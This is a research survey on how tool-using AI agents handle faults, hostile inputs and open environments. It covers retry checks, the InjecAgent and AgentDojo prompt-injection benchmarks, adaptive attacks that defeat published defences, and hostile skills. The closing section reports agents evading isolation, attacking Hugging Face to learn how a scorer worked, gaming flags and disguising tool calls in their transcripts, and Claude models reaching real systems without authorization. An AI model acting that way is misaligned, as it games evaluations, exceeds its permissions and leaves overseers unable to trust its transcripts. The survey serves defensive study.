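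The execution failures in ToolBench-X are further evidence of this. They are mostly visible timeouts and crashes, yet the models averaged 32.6% on them, well below their 58.1% on output drift. The limit on retries may explain part of this gap. Fault type alone therefore can't explain the disagreement between the two studies.

Silent faults probably make a difference. AgentNoiseBench adds wrong, incomplete and misleading tool results to tasks from two existing benchmarks. On its customer service tasks, GPT-5.2 fell from 81% to 61% and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from 73% to 57%, according to scores compiled by Dong, Yang and colleagues. Rabanser and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on customer service tasks, so the model and the broad type of task don't seem to be the main reasons for their milder results. However, AgentNoiseBench counts a success only if the whole run stays valid, so some of the drop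 may come from stricter scoring.

Differences in model ability are an even less likely explanation, because the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested include GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 struggled on ToolBench-X. The tasks may matter more, because an agent on GAIA that can't open one web page can often find the same fact on another, while one unresolved fault in ToolBench-X usually prevents a correct answer.

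The interface tests also required different skills. Rabanser and colleagues might rename "reservation_id" to "reservationId", but they put the new name in the tool definition that the agent reads. In ToolBench-X, the agent may read an old definition, find out about the change only when a call goes wrong, and have to infer the new name from the error.

The best explanation of the disagreement combines how many faults reached the agents, what kind they were, and how freely the agents could retry. A direct test would inject the same faults into both sets of tasks and vary the number of automatic retries. Until someone runs this test, a robustness score is hard to interpret without a count of the faults that reached the agent.

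The newest model Rabanser and colleagues tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out in May 2026, and ToolBench-X tested models from roughly the same generation. Neither set of scores reliably predicts how models released since then handle faults.

### Checking before retrying

For non-atomic failures, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues propose code that checks the environment before it repeats a call. In the refund example, it would work like this:

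1. The harness sends the refund request with an idempotency key, a label that identifies this particular refund.
2. If the call times out, the harness waits and then looks in the ledger for a refund on order 4417.
3. If the refund is there, the harness reports success and does not retry.
4. If the ledger gives no clear answer, the harness waits and checks again, up to a limit.
5. If the refund is missing, the harness repeats the request with the same key. A payment system that supports such keys will recognise a request it has already carried out and won't pay again.

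An agent that checks the ledger before retrying a refund still needs an idempotency key, because the ledger can be out of date. Suppose 60% of timed-out refunds went through, and the ledger fails to show one in ten of those in time. Without a key, retrying every timed-out refund would cause double payments in 60% of cases, and checking first would reduce that to 6%. A payment system that recognises the key could prevent most of the remaining double payments.

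Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks using Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one, the agent activated a customer's account and sent a welcome message, and in the other, it recorded an invoice. At the highest fault level, there was a 35% chance of a timeout after the action and a 25% chance of a delayed update. Each figure below comes from 25 runs.

| Task | Fault level | Runs with duplicate actions: blind retry | Runs with duplicate actions: check first | Success: blind retry | Success: check first |
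|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activate customer | Low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Activate customer | Medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
| Activate customer | High | 72% | 20% | 64% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Low | 32% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Record invoice | Medium | 52% | 16% | 96% | 96% |
| Record invoice | High | 76% | 20% | 96% | 100% |

Checking first reduced duplicates in all six settings, and the reduction was statistically significant at the 5% level in four. The difference in success rates was significant only for customer activation at the highest fault level.

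The invoice results show why the final state can be a poor measure of success. At the highest fault level, blind retrying succeeded in 96% of runs but duplicated an action in 76%. A grader that checked only for a correct invoice record would miss nearly all the duplicates. The script for the shop's refund task would catch a double payment, because it requires exactly one refund.

The baseline agent was instructed to retry without checking the record and to leave out idempotency keys. Without these instructions, an agent might have checked first, so the experiment measures the harm from blind retrying, not the harm a typical agent would do. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of checking from the effect of using keys.

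A separate test of customer activation compared three versions. Blind retrying succeeded in about 58% of runs and produced duplicates in 42%. Checking first and retrying only if necessary succeeded in 72%, with duplicates in 28%. Checking but never retrying did best, with 80% success and duplicates in 20%. These results suggest that most of the benefit came from the check. They don't show that retries are harmful, because it would take over 200 runs per version to rule out chance as the explanation for the gap between 80% and 72%.

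Someone also has to write a suitable check for each action. A check that only confirms that a refund exists would miss a case where the tool recorded the wrong amount. Some actions, such as a phone call to a supplier, leave no record that the harness can read.

### Replaying faults and testing tools

The outage described earlier made two equally good agents look different because it affected only one of them. A replayable fault plan avoids this by giving both agents the same faults under the same conditions. *ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) used such plans for 6,800 simulated tasks involving database records, searches, files and schedules. A plan might make the third call to a particular tool time out, and a fixed random seed makes the fault repeat exactly. Two agents can still encounter different faults if one never makes that third call.

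Three simple rule-based programs, not language models, were run on 1,000 of the tasks. One did not repair its calls, and the other two corrected common mistakes in theirs. Each solved 25.0% of the tasks.

| | No repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery after timeouts | 0% | 50.2% |
| Success on timeout tasks | 49.9% | 50.2% |
| Recovery after interface changes | 0% | 49.7% |
| Success on interface-change tasks | 50.3% | 49.7% |
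| Success on permission and request-limit tasks | 0% | 0% |

Because Sigdel and Baral used the same faults in every run, they could see that the repair rules improved recovery but hardly changed the number of completed tasks. A single overall score would have hidden the improvement, and a recovery score alone would have exaggerated its value. The zeros are harder to interpret, because the programs may have been too simple or some of the tasks may have been impossible. The checks that Sigdel and Baral describe cover the structure of each task, but not whether an agent can still solve it under its faults.

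Testing an agent with a fault plan doesn't show whether its tools work. *Open, Reliable, and Collective* (Dang, Dao and Jiang, 2026) distinguishes an agent's accuracy in using tools from the accuracy of the tools themselves. The paper's toolbox, OpenTools, records each tool's version, test results and known risks. When a user reports a failure and a maintainer accepts the report, the case becomes a regression test that maintainers can rerun to check whether the problem has returned.

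Such tests can catch faults that an error log would miss. If the shop keeps a test order whose correct record it knows, it can detect when a lookup starts returning old data. But OpenTools relies on maintainers to start the tests, so a tool could return wrong results for some time before anyone checks it.

Dang and colleagues compared their 42 tools with an older set of 13, using the same agents and models. Average accuracy was about 5–22% higher in relative terms with the 42 tools. For a ReAct agent, it rose from 49.3% to 58.2% with GPT-4o mini and from 74.2% to 78.1% with GPT-5 mini. These gains don't measure the value of regression tests, because the larger set also included new and more specialised tools, such as maze solvers.

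### Training agents to recover

Dong, Yang and colleagues used their logged errors to train Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. They ran nine models on the same tasks with faulty tools, compared the successful and failed runs, and extracted 1,170 rules for recovering from mistakes. They then trained Qwen3-8B on its own successful runs and on corrected versions of its failures. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning, adding tool faults to a quarter of the practice runs.

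On the customer service tasks in AgentNoiseBench, the model's score after training rose from 14.1% to 38.4% with faulty tools and from 26.2% to 62.1% with working tools. The original model kept 54% of its accuracy when the tools were faulty, and the trained model kept 62%. If that share had stayed at 54%, the trained model would have scored about 33% with faulty tools. About 5 of the 24 points gained with faulty tools therefore reflect greater resistance to faults, and the rest reflect general improvement at the tasks.

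The training did better on this measure in AgentNoiseBench's other set of tasks, which involve deliveries, shops and travel. With faulty tools, the model kept 54% of its accuracy, up from 29%, but its final score was still only 9.4%. All the tool faults in training were recognisable errors, so the model had no practice with lookups that return outdated records without any sign of an error.

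## What happens when tools or their output are hostile?

Suppose an outside seller shipped the kettle, and the order record includes a note from that seller. When the customer asks for her $40 back, the agent looks up the order and reads the note, which contains text meant to make the agent pay the refund into the seller's account. The lookup has worked correctly, because the note is part of the record, but the seller gets the money if the agent obeys the note.

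A prompt injection is text that is meant to make an agent follow an attacker's instructions. Researchers call it indirect when it arrives in content the agent reads while working, such as tool output, and direct when the attacker types it to the agent as a user.

Attacks are harder to predict than faults because attackers adapt. If the lookup returns a stale record 1% of the time, the shop can measure that rate on a sample of orders and expect much the same rate next month. An attacker picks the orders and wording most likely to work, tries again after a failure, and changes approach when the shop adds a defence, so the success rate of last month's attacks is a poor guide to next month's.

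The tool itself can also be hostile. The shop might install a free currency converter whose code sends customer records to its developer, or whose description contains instructions that serve the developer. Telling the agent to distrust tool results would not solve this, because the agent has to rely on the description to use the tool, and the code runs whether or not the agent trusts the results.

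Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection against several deployed applications in 2023. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), these attacks work because language models process text without reliably separating trusted instructions from everything else in their context.

### InjecAgent and AgentDojo

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang et al., 2024) was the first benchmark for indirect injection against agents with tools. It combines 17 user requests, such as finding reviews of a dentist, with 62 attacker goals to make 1,054 cases. Thirty of the goals harm the user directly, for example by transferring money or unlocking a door, and 32 steal private data. Each case starts just after a tool returns the attacker's text. A direct-harm attack succeeds if the agent's next action is the harmful tool call, while a theft succeeds only if the agent retrieves the data and sends it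 to the attacker.

A GPT-4 agent using a ReAct prompt carried out the attacker's goal in 23.6% of valid runs, even though the prompt told it to avoid harmful tool calls. Reinforcing the injected instructions raised the rate to 47.0%. For a GPT-4 agent fine-tuned to call tools, the rate was 6.6% without reinforcement and 7.1% with it. For Claude 2, reinforcement lowered the rate from 11.4% to 3.4%, so it does not make the attack more effective against every model.

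InjecAgent's cases end after a step or two, and their success criterion ignores whether the agent finishes the user's task. This matters because an agent that does nothing is perfectly safe. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, therefore reported three quantities, which have since become standard:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves when nobody is attacking it.
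- Utility under attack is the share of attacked episodes in which it still solves the user's task.
- Attack success rate is the share of attacked episodes in which the attacker's goal is met.

Papers define the second quantity slightly differently. Debenedetti and colleagues count an attacked episode as a success only if the attack had no side effects, whereas *RAISED* (2026) requires only that the user's task succeeded. An agent that refunds the customer but also pays the seller therefore passes only under the *RAISED* definition.

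AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The first version paired these tasks with attacker goals to make 629 test cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number at over 900. The agent has to plan and make its own tool calls, and ordinary code checks the final state of the environment to see whether the user's or the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the grader because an injection might hijack it too.

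| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34.5% | 18.3% | 20.0% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often fail at the attacker's task even when they attempt it. Command R+ has the lowest attack success rate, but it also fails most ordinary tasks. Claude 3 Opus is an exception to this trend. It completes almost the same share of tasks as GPT-4o when there is no attack, and its attack success rate is about a quarter of GPT-4o's.

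One defence for GPT-4o was a separate model that scanned tool results for injections. It cut the attack success rate from roughly half to about 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent solved only 21% of user tasks under attack, compared with 50% without the defence. Another defence, a tool filter, had the agent choose the tools it would need before reading any untrusted content, and let it use no others. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5% with no loss of utility.

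The filter works well when the user's task only involves reading data and the attacker needs to change or send something. It can't help when the task and the attack need the same tools, as they did in 17% of the cases. The shop's agent would have this problem, since it needs the refund tool to pay the customer and the seller wants it to use the same tool.

### Two hundred attempts

An attack success rate of 1% may sound safe, but an attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

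$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.01$ and $k = 200$, this is $1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$. A seller who put text in 200 order notes would have an 87% chance of diverting at least one refund. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, a 1% success rate that Anthropic measured against an adaptive attacker is still a meaningful risk.

Real attempts are not independent, because some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Suppose the 1% average came from an attack that always works in one situation out of a hundred and never works in the rest. Repeating the attack 200 times in one randomly chosen situation would still have only a 1% chance of success. For an attacker who repeats the same kind of attempt, the formula gives the highest probability of success consistent with a given average. An attacker who learns from each failure can exceed that probability.

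The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from the security firm Gray Swan that show the difference:

| Attempts | Attacks on Opus 4.5 that succeeded | Prediction from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The measured rate grows more slowly than it would if attempts were independent, but 63% is far above the 4.7% that a single-attempt test would give. The rate also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that in one setting, attacks on the next model, Opus 4.6, succeeded 17.8% of the time after one attempt and 78.6% after 200 (57.1% with extra safeguards). In a constrained coding environment, the rate was 0%.

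Later models resist prompt injection better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Gray Swan's attacks succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 200 would still have about a 24% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

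TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed against direct injections in OpenAI's tests, but that attacks succeeded more often when the text arrived through tools and outside content. A good score on direct injection would therefore not show that the shop's sellers' notes are safe.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

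Many published defences looked strong because researchers tested them on a fixed list of attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some of the 12 protect against prompt injection, and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden output from a model. Most had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Three of the results on AgentDojo show how large the change was:

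| Defence | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so the model can tell which parts to trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore instructions in data | 2% | 96% |

Detectors did little better. Of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested, the most resistant, PIGuard, still let 71% of attacks through. They also held a contest with more than 500 participants. Their automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

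These attackers had advantages that the seller would lack. Nasr and colleagues gave them large computing budgets, and the automated attacks on detectors had access to each detector's confidence. A seller who writes order notes may learn only whether the money arrived, so the 95% figures are poor forecasts of what would happen in the shop. But they show that the low original scores came from weak attacks, and some defences failed even when the attacker knew less. MELON, which compares the agent's tool calls in two runs, let through 76% of attacks designed without knowledge of the defence and 95% of those designed with it.

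*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap with attackers that could only see the outcomes of their attempts and revise them. For Qwen3-4B, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 11.5 points. How much a defence weakens depends on the attacker, so an attack success rate means little without a description of the attacker.

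### From an average to a bound

Tests with honest faults estimate an average: how often the agent succeeds when tools fail at a given rate. With an attacker, the quantity of interest is the worst case,

$$B(\pi, \mathcal{A}) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \Pr(\text{attacker's goal is met} \mid \pi, a)$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, including its defences, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of strategies open to the attacker. A strategy can include many attempts, so the unit of observation becomes a whole campaign instead of a single episode. The research problem is to show that $B$ stays below some acceptable level for a stated attacker.

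The set $\mathcal{A}$ depends on what the attacker controls, what it knows and what resources it has. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the attacker controls at least one source of untrusted content, knows how the whole system works and can keep refining its attacks, but can't change the model's weights or the code that enforces the rules. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) adds a limit of ten rounds of queries. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends reporting task performance, the versions of the model and harness, and the agent's permissions alongside security claims.

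Testing can only give a lower bound on $B$. If the best attack a researcher finds succeeds 20% of the time, $B$ is at least about 20%, but a better attack may exist. As Nasr and colleagues put it, an empirical evaluation can at most fail to prove that a defence is broken.

In Opus 5's best result, no attack on its browser agent succeeded in 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder. If those scenarios were a random sample of the attacks the agent will face, the result would rule out success rates above about 2.3% with 95% confidence. But a determined attacker does not choose attacks at random, so this figure is not a bound on $B$, and testing more scenarios from the same source would not make it one.

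### Limiting what untrusted text can influence

An upper bound has to come from the design of the system, which aims to prevent harm even when the model is fooled. In a plan-then-execute design, the agent fixes its sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted data. The shop's agent might plan to look up the order, check that the kettle is back, and refund the original card. The seller's note can't add a step that pays someone else, however persuasive it is.

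The seller could still lie about the kettle's condition. If the plan makes the refund depend on the note's contents, a lie can change the outcome without changing the plan. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing that manipulates an agent into recommending that hotel, which involves no unauthorised action.

*CapLite* (2026) describes a defence for small models that also controls where the values in a tool call come from. A component called the Mediator stops text the agent has only read from filling sensitive parts of a call, such as the account that receives a refund in the shop. Across eight models, the full system solved only 25.6% of tasks when there was no attack. Without the Mediator, it solved 5.6 percentage points more, but 106 of 7,432 attacks (1.4%) succeeded.

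With the check, the system therefore fails about 18% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. That is a large loss for preventing a 1.4% attack success rate if each attacker gets one try. With 200 independent tries, the same rate would give an attacker a 94% chance of at least one success, and losing those tasks looks more reasonable for an agent that handles money.

Other designs give up some security to keep more utility. In *Twin Agent* (2026), one agent explores untrusted material and passes only short hints to a second agent, which can act. Shorter hints leave less room for an attack but carry less useful information, so the developer can choose how to balance security and utility. The design lowered attack success rates in three sets of tests, but it has no formal guarantee, and stronger attacks might defeat it.

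Simple rules in ordinary code can also hold up well. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker that learned from its failures tried to extract secrets from nine defended configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A filter that checked the model's output before delivery let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, checking for a leaked secret is an unusually clear task, whereas catching a misdirected refund would require someone to write a rule about who may receive one.

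A single restriction is rarely enough. *MATRA* (2026), a security analysis of the agent OpenClaw, found that isolating the agent's code blocked some of the routes through which customer data could leak but left others open. It recommends several layers of control, including giving the agent only the permissions it needs.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines security for these designs by comparing the agent with an imaginary reference agent, which has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is secure if an injection lets the attacker learn nothing that the reference agent would not already have revealed. A rule that no private data may leave the system would be too strict, because a useful agent has to send some out. For example, if the shop's agent always tells the seller that a return has arrived, the reference agent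 does too, so this does not count as a leak.

Benchmarks can also understate how much useful work restrictions prevent. An agent that ignores every instruction it finds in tool results may do well on AgentDojo, but real work often requires following instructions from third parties, such as software set-up steps. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses, includes such helpful instructions, along with longer tasks that the agent can't fully plan in advance.

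### Hostile skills and tool servers

Untrusted text is harder to isolate when the agent has to follow it to do its job, such as a skill, which is a package of instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Agents also get tools from shared servers run by other people, who can change a tool's description or code after the shop has approved it. The shop would therefore need to pin and recheck its tools as well as its model.

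*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests skills and the local files around them, but not remote servers. It adapts 47 ordinary tasks into 155 cases in which the user's request is harmless and the hostile material is in the skill, its scripts, the agent's stored memory or other supporting files. An attack counts as successful if a script written for that case finds evidence of the intended unsafe behaviour, such as leaked data in the agent's output. Two language models reviewed the benchmark and judged that the script matched the described attack in 87% and 95% of cases, so some verdicts may be wrong.

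| Harness | Model | Attack success rate | Task success under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 17.4% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 20.6% |
| Claude Code | Opus 4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% |

These are six of the nine combinations tested, including the most and least vulnerable. With GLM-5.1, the attack success rate was 17 percentage points higher in Codex than in Claude Code. That gap is about three unpaired standard errors, though the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because several cases can share a task. With MiniMax-M2.7, the harness made almost no difference. A security score, like an ordinary benchmark score, therefore describes the model and harness together.

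Attacks that relied on misleading context, such as false examples or summaries, succeeded 58.7% of the time on average, compared with 19.2% for those that required the agent to run through a compromised program or loader. Jin and colleagues suggest that agents are more cautious about changes to running software than about information that seems relevant to the task.

On a subset of 60 cases, Codex with GPT-5.4 succeeded at the user's task 50.0% of the time without the hostile material and 31.7% with it. Some attacks also succeeded in runs where the agent completed the user's task in full, so a user who checked only the finished work could miss them.

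Two defences were tested on the same subset. Giving Codex a trusted written policy about what to believe reduced the number of successful attacks, but also the number of completed tasks. In Claude Code, guardrails against risky tool calls blocked several of them, but the overall attack success rate did not fall.

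## What happens when the environment is open?

In an open environment, other people can change the systems an agent is using, and the agent's mistakes can affect people outside the test. Some may try to steer the agent, such as a seller who plants a note in an order record, but most are just using the same systems. An employee refunds an order, a courier scans a parcel, or a web designer moves a button. A constrained environment keeps these everyday changes out of the test and contains the agent's mistakes.

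### Changes the agent did not cause

At 10:00, the shop's agent looks up order 4417 and sees that the customer has returned the kettle and nobody has refunded her. It asks the warehouse whether the kettle is damaged. While it waits, the customer phones the shop, and an employee refunds her $40. The warehouse then reports that the kettle is fine, and the agent pays her another $40. Both replies were true when the agent received them, and a refund was the right decision at 10:00, but the employee's refund made it the wrong one before the agent acted.

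The employee's refund is an exogenous change, meaning a change in the environment that the agent did not cause. If such changes to an order occur at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per minute, the chance that a record is out of date $\tau$ minutes after the agent reads it is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

With an average of one change per 1,000 minutes, the chance that the record has changed since the agent read it is 0.2% after two minutes and 16% after three hours. The agent can reduce the risk by rereading the record just before it pays. In a closed test, $\lambda$ is zero, so an agent that never rereads scores as well as one that always does.

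*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a related skill, knowing when not to act. The benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask a question in the other, where something is missing, contradictory or broken. An agent that always acts, or always refuses, passes no pairs. The best of 17 models passed 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have completed but only 59.1% of those where they should have refused or asked a question. In one task, seven models canceled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other.

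In some of these tasks, the agent could discover the problem only through its tool calls. In 74% of the failures on such tasks, the agent had already seen the problem in a tool result but went ahead.

Every problem in the benchmark was in place before the agent started, and only the agent's own actions changed anything during an episode. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation, because in a shared system a correct decision can become incorrect partway through the task. They suggest a future version in which, for example, someone else cancels the reservation while the agent is working. Agents would probably find that harder, since many of them overlooked a problem that was present from the start, and they would also have to check again for new ones.

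### Trained in one world and tested in another

Even if the environment doesn't change during an episode, it can differ from the one in which the agent learned to use its tools. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. They built a sandbox with 12 tools for looking up places, phone numbers, distances and ticket prices, and used 6,050 questions for training and 880 for testing. They trained one version of the model by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate worked examples, and another by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for correct answers in the right format. Both versions became highly accurate as long as the tools behaved as they had in training.

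The researchers then changed the users' wording, the tools, the tools' replies or the whole subject area. The table shows the results of supervised fine-tuning on the hardest task of each of four types. The first three columns give the change in accuracy from the closed environment, in percentage points. The last gives the share of impossible tasks that the model correctly declined.

| Model | A familiar tool name has a new meaning | An error message names a replacement tool | Tools must run in the opposite order | A necessary tool has failed for good |
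|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 | 12.2% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2% |
| After fine-tuning with disturbances | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6% |

The untrained model lost less accuracy than the one with ordinary fine-tuning, but its accuracy may have been lower to begin with. The fall in refusals from 12.2% to 0.2% is clearer evidence that training in a closed world did harm. All the worked examples were successes, so none included a case where the right response was to stop.

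The model trained by reinforcement learning held up better than the fine-tuned one when tools changed their names or when an error message named a replacement, but it also did badly when the order of the tools was reversed. When a necessary tool failed permanently, the fine-tuned model tended to ignore the error, while the other often wrote that the tool seemed unavailable and then made up an answer. Lv and colleagues think this is because the rewards were designed as if every question had an answer.

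The paper also says that robustness declined as training went on. Its results on these tasks don't fit this claim well, because the loss in the first column fell from 67.7 points after 200 steps of fine-tuning to 50.4 after 800.

Adding disturbances to 30% of the training examples worked well as a remedy (last row of the table), but each type of disturbance mainly protected against similar ones. When the training disturbances were all permanent tool failures, the model declined 99.2% of the impossible tasks but still lost 31.7 to 38.9 points on the other three kinds of task. When they were all unexpected replies, it lost only 3.2 points on the task with a replacement tool but declined just 1.7% of the impossible ones.

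This makes it hard to prepare an agent for an open environment, because nobody can list every surprise in advance. A larger model might generalize better from one type of surprise to another. Lv and colleagues tested only one 7-billion-parameter model in one narrow subject, so we can't predict from their results how a leading model would do.

### Live websites and simulated clocks

A more direct test is to run the agent in an environment that changes. Mind2Web, an early benchmark for web agents, uses saved copies of web pages. *WebCanvas* (2024) moved 542 Mind2Web tasks to the live web, where the best agent completed 23.1% of them. Models that did well on the saved pages did not always do well on the live ones. Results also varied with the location of the agent's IP address, so *WebCanvas* recommends keeping the set-up the same.

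*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Human graders found that most agents completed only about 30% of the tasks. Later that year, Kapoor and colleagues tested 22 combinations of model and harness on the benchmark, and the best scored 42.3%. Some of the improvement probably came from better agents, but the websites may also have changed between the two tests, which nobody can now check. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so little can be inferred from their scores about current agents.

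The second-best combination scored 40.0%, which is 2.3 points below the best, and with 300 tasks a gap that small could easily be due to chance. But the best cost $171 and the second-best cost $1,577. Even if HAL's accounting error made the larger figure twice the true cost, the second-best still cost more than four times as much as the best.

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) takes a middle course, using a simulated world that keeps changing while the agent works. Its 1,120 scenarios take place on a simulated phone with twelve apps. In one, the agent messages several colleagues to ask who should order a cab, and must order one itself if nobody answers within three minutes. In another, a friend may reply to suggest a different meeting time, and the agent then has to update the calendar.

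The clock in Gaia2 runs while the model is thinking. *ARE* (2025), the original report on the benchmark, contrasts this with Vending-Bench, in which time moves only when the agent acts, however long it thinks, and each day's events arrive together in the morning. GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had the best overall score on Gaia2, 42%, but failed on the time-sensitive tasks. Froger and colleagues found that models with stronger reasoning were often slower.

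The time a model takes to answer depends partly on the provider's computers, so the same model could score differently on a busy day. Froger and colleagues reduce this problem by pausing the simulated clock during outages and when a provider limits requests. They can't remove it entirely, because the test also measures ordinary differences in speed.

Gaia2 also has a stricter definition of success. The grader doesn't limit how much an agent reads, but it compares every action that changes the environment with a list of intended actions. The contents have to match, the order has to make sense, and each action has to fall within its time window. On 450 human-labeled runs, the grader agreed with the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a language model judging alone.

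These designs give up different things:

| | Saved pages | Simulated world with scheduled events | Live websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Mind2Web | Gaia2 | Online-Mind2Web |
| What can change during an episode | Nothing outside the agent's control | Whatever the designers scheduled | Anything |
| Can a second agent face the same conditions? | Yes | Yes, apart from differences in speed | Only roughly |
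| Do the right answers stay right? | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Can the agent look up the benchmark's answers? | No | No | Yes, if they are online |
| Can the agent affect outsiders? | No | No | Yes |

Tests on live websites are hard to repeat because a site can change between one agent's run and the next. Answers can also go out of date, as happened in ReAct's test with a question about a hotel that had since grown. Some tasks can stop working entirely. Agents may also find a benchmark's answers online, as some did on AssistantBench.

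Gaia2 avoids these problems because its designers wrote the events in advance. For the same reason, it can't test how an agent handles events they didn't anticipate. A good result on Gaia2 is therefore evidence that an agent can handle interruptions and deadlines, but weaker evidence that it can handle the web.

The last row of the table is the most serious for people outside the test. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* defines openness by what an agent's actions can affect rather than how rich its surroundings look. An environment that lets an agent send a single short request to a real bank is open, even though a vast simulated landscape can be closed. Researchers can therefore mistake an open environment for a closed one.

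### How agents reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent attacks test software to obtain a secret string called a flag. OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from one another, but according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

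The trouble usually started with agents whose tasks were impossible because of an accident in the benchmark's design. These agents looked for another way to pass and soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject flags obtained this way. As far as METR knows, OpenAI's scorer made no such check. Agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. They joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned task.

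The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained tool calls that agents had disguised, though only in small ways. The agents were targeting the scorer, and Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. This still matters for research because a transcript is usually the best evidence of what an agent did, and these agents could alter theirs.

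The investigation's three researchers had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not cover earlier incidents during training or the later breach of OpenAI's own systems.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. In September, Anthropic added a fourth in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

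In all four cases, the prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Because of a configuration mistake, it did have access, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that had built the tests knew. The models therefore did not have to break out of anything, unlike OpenAI's agents. The prompts didn't say which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic found no coordination between agents and no attempts to hide evidence.

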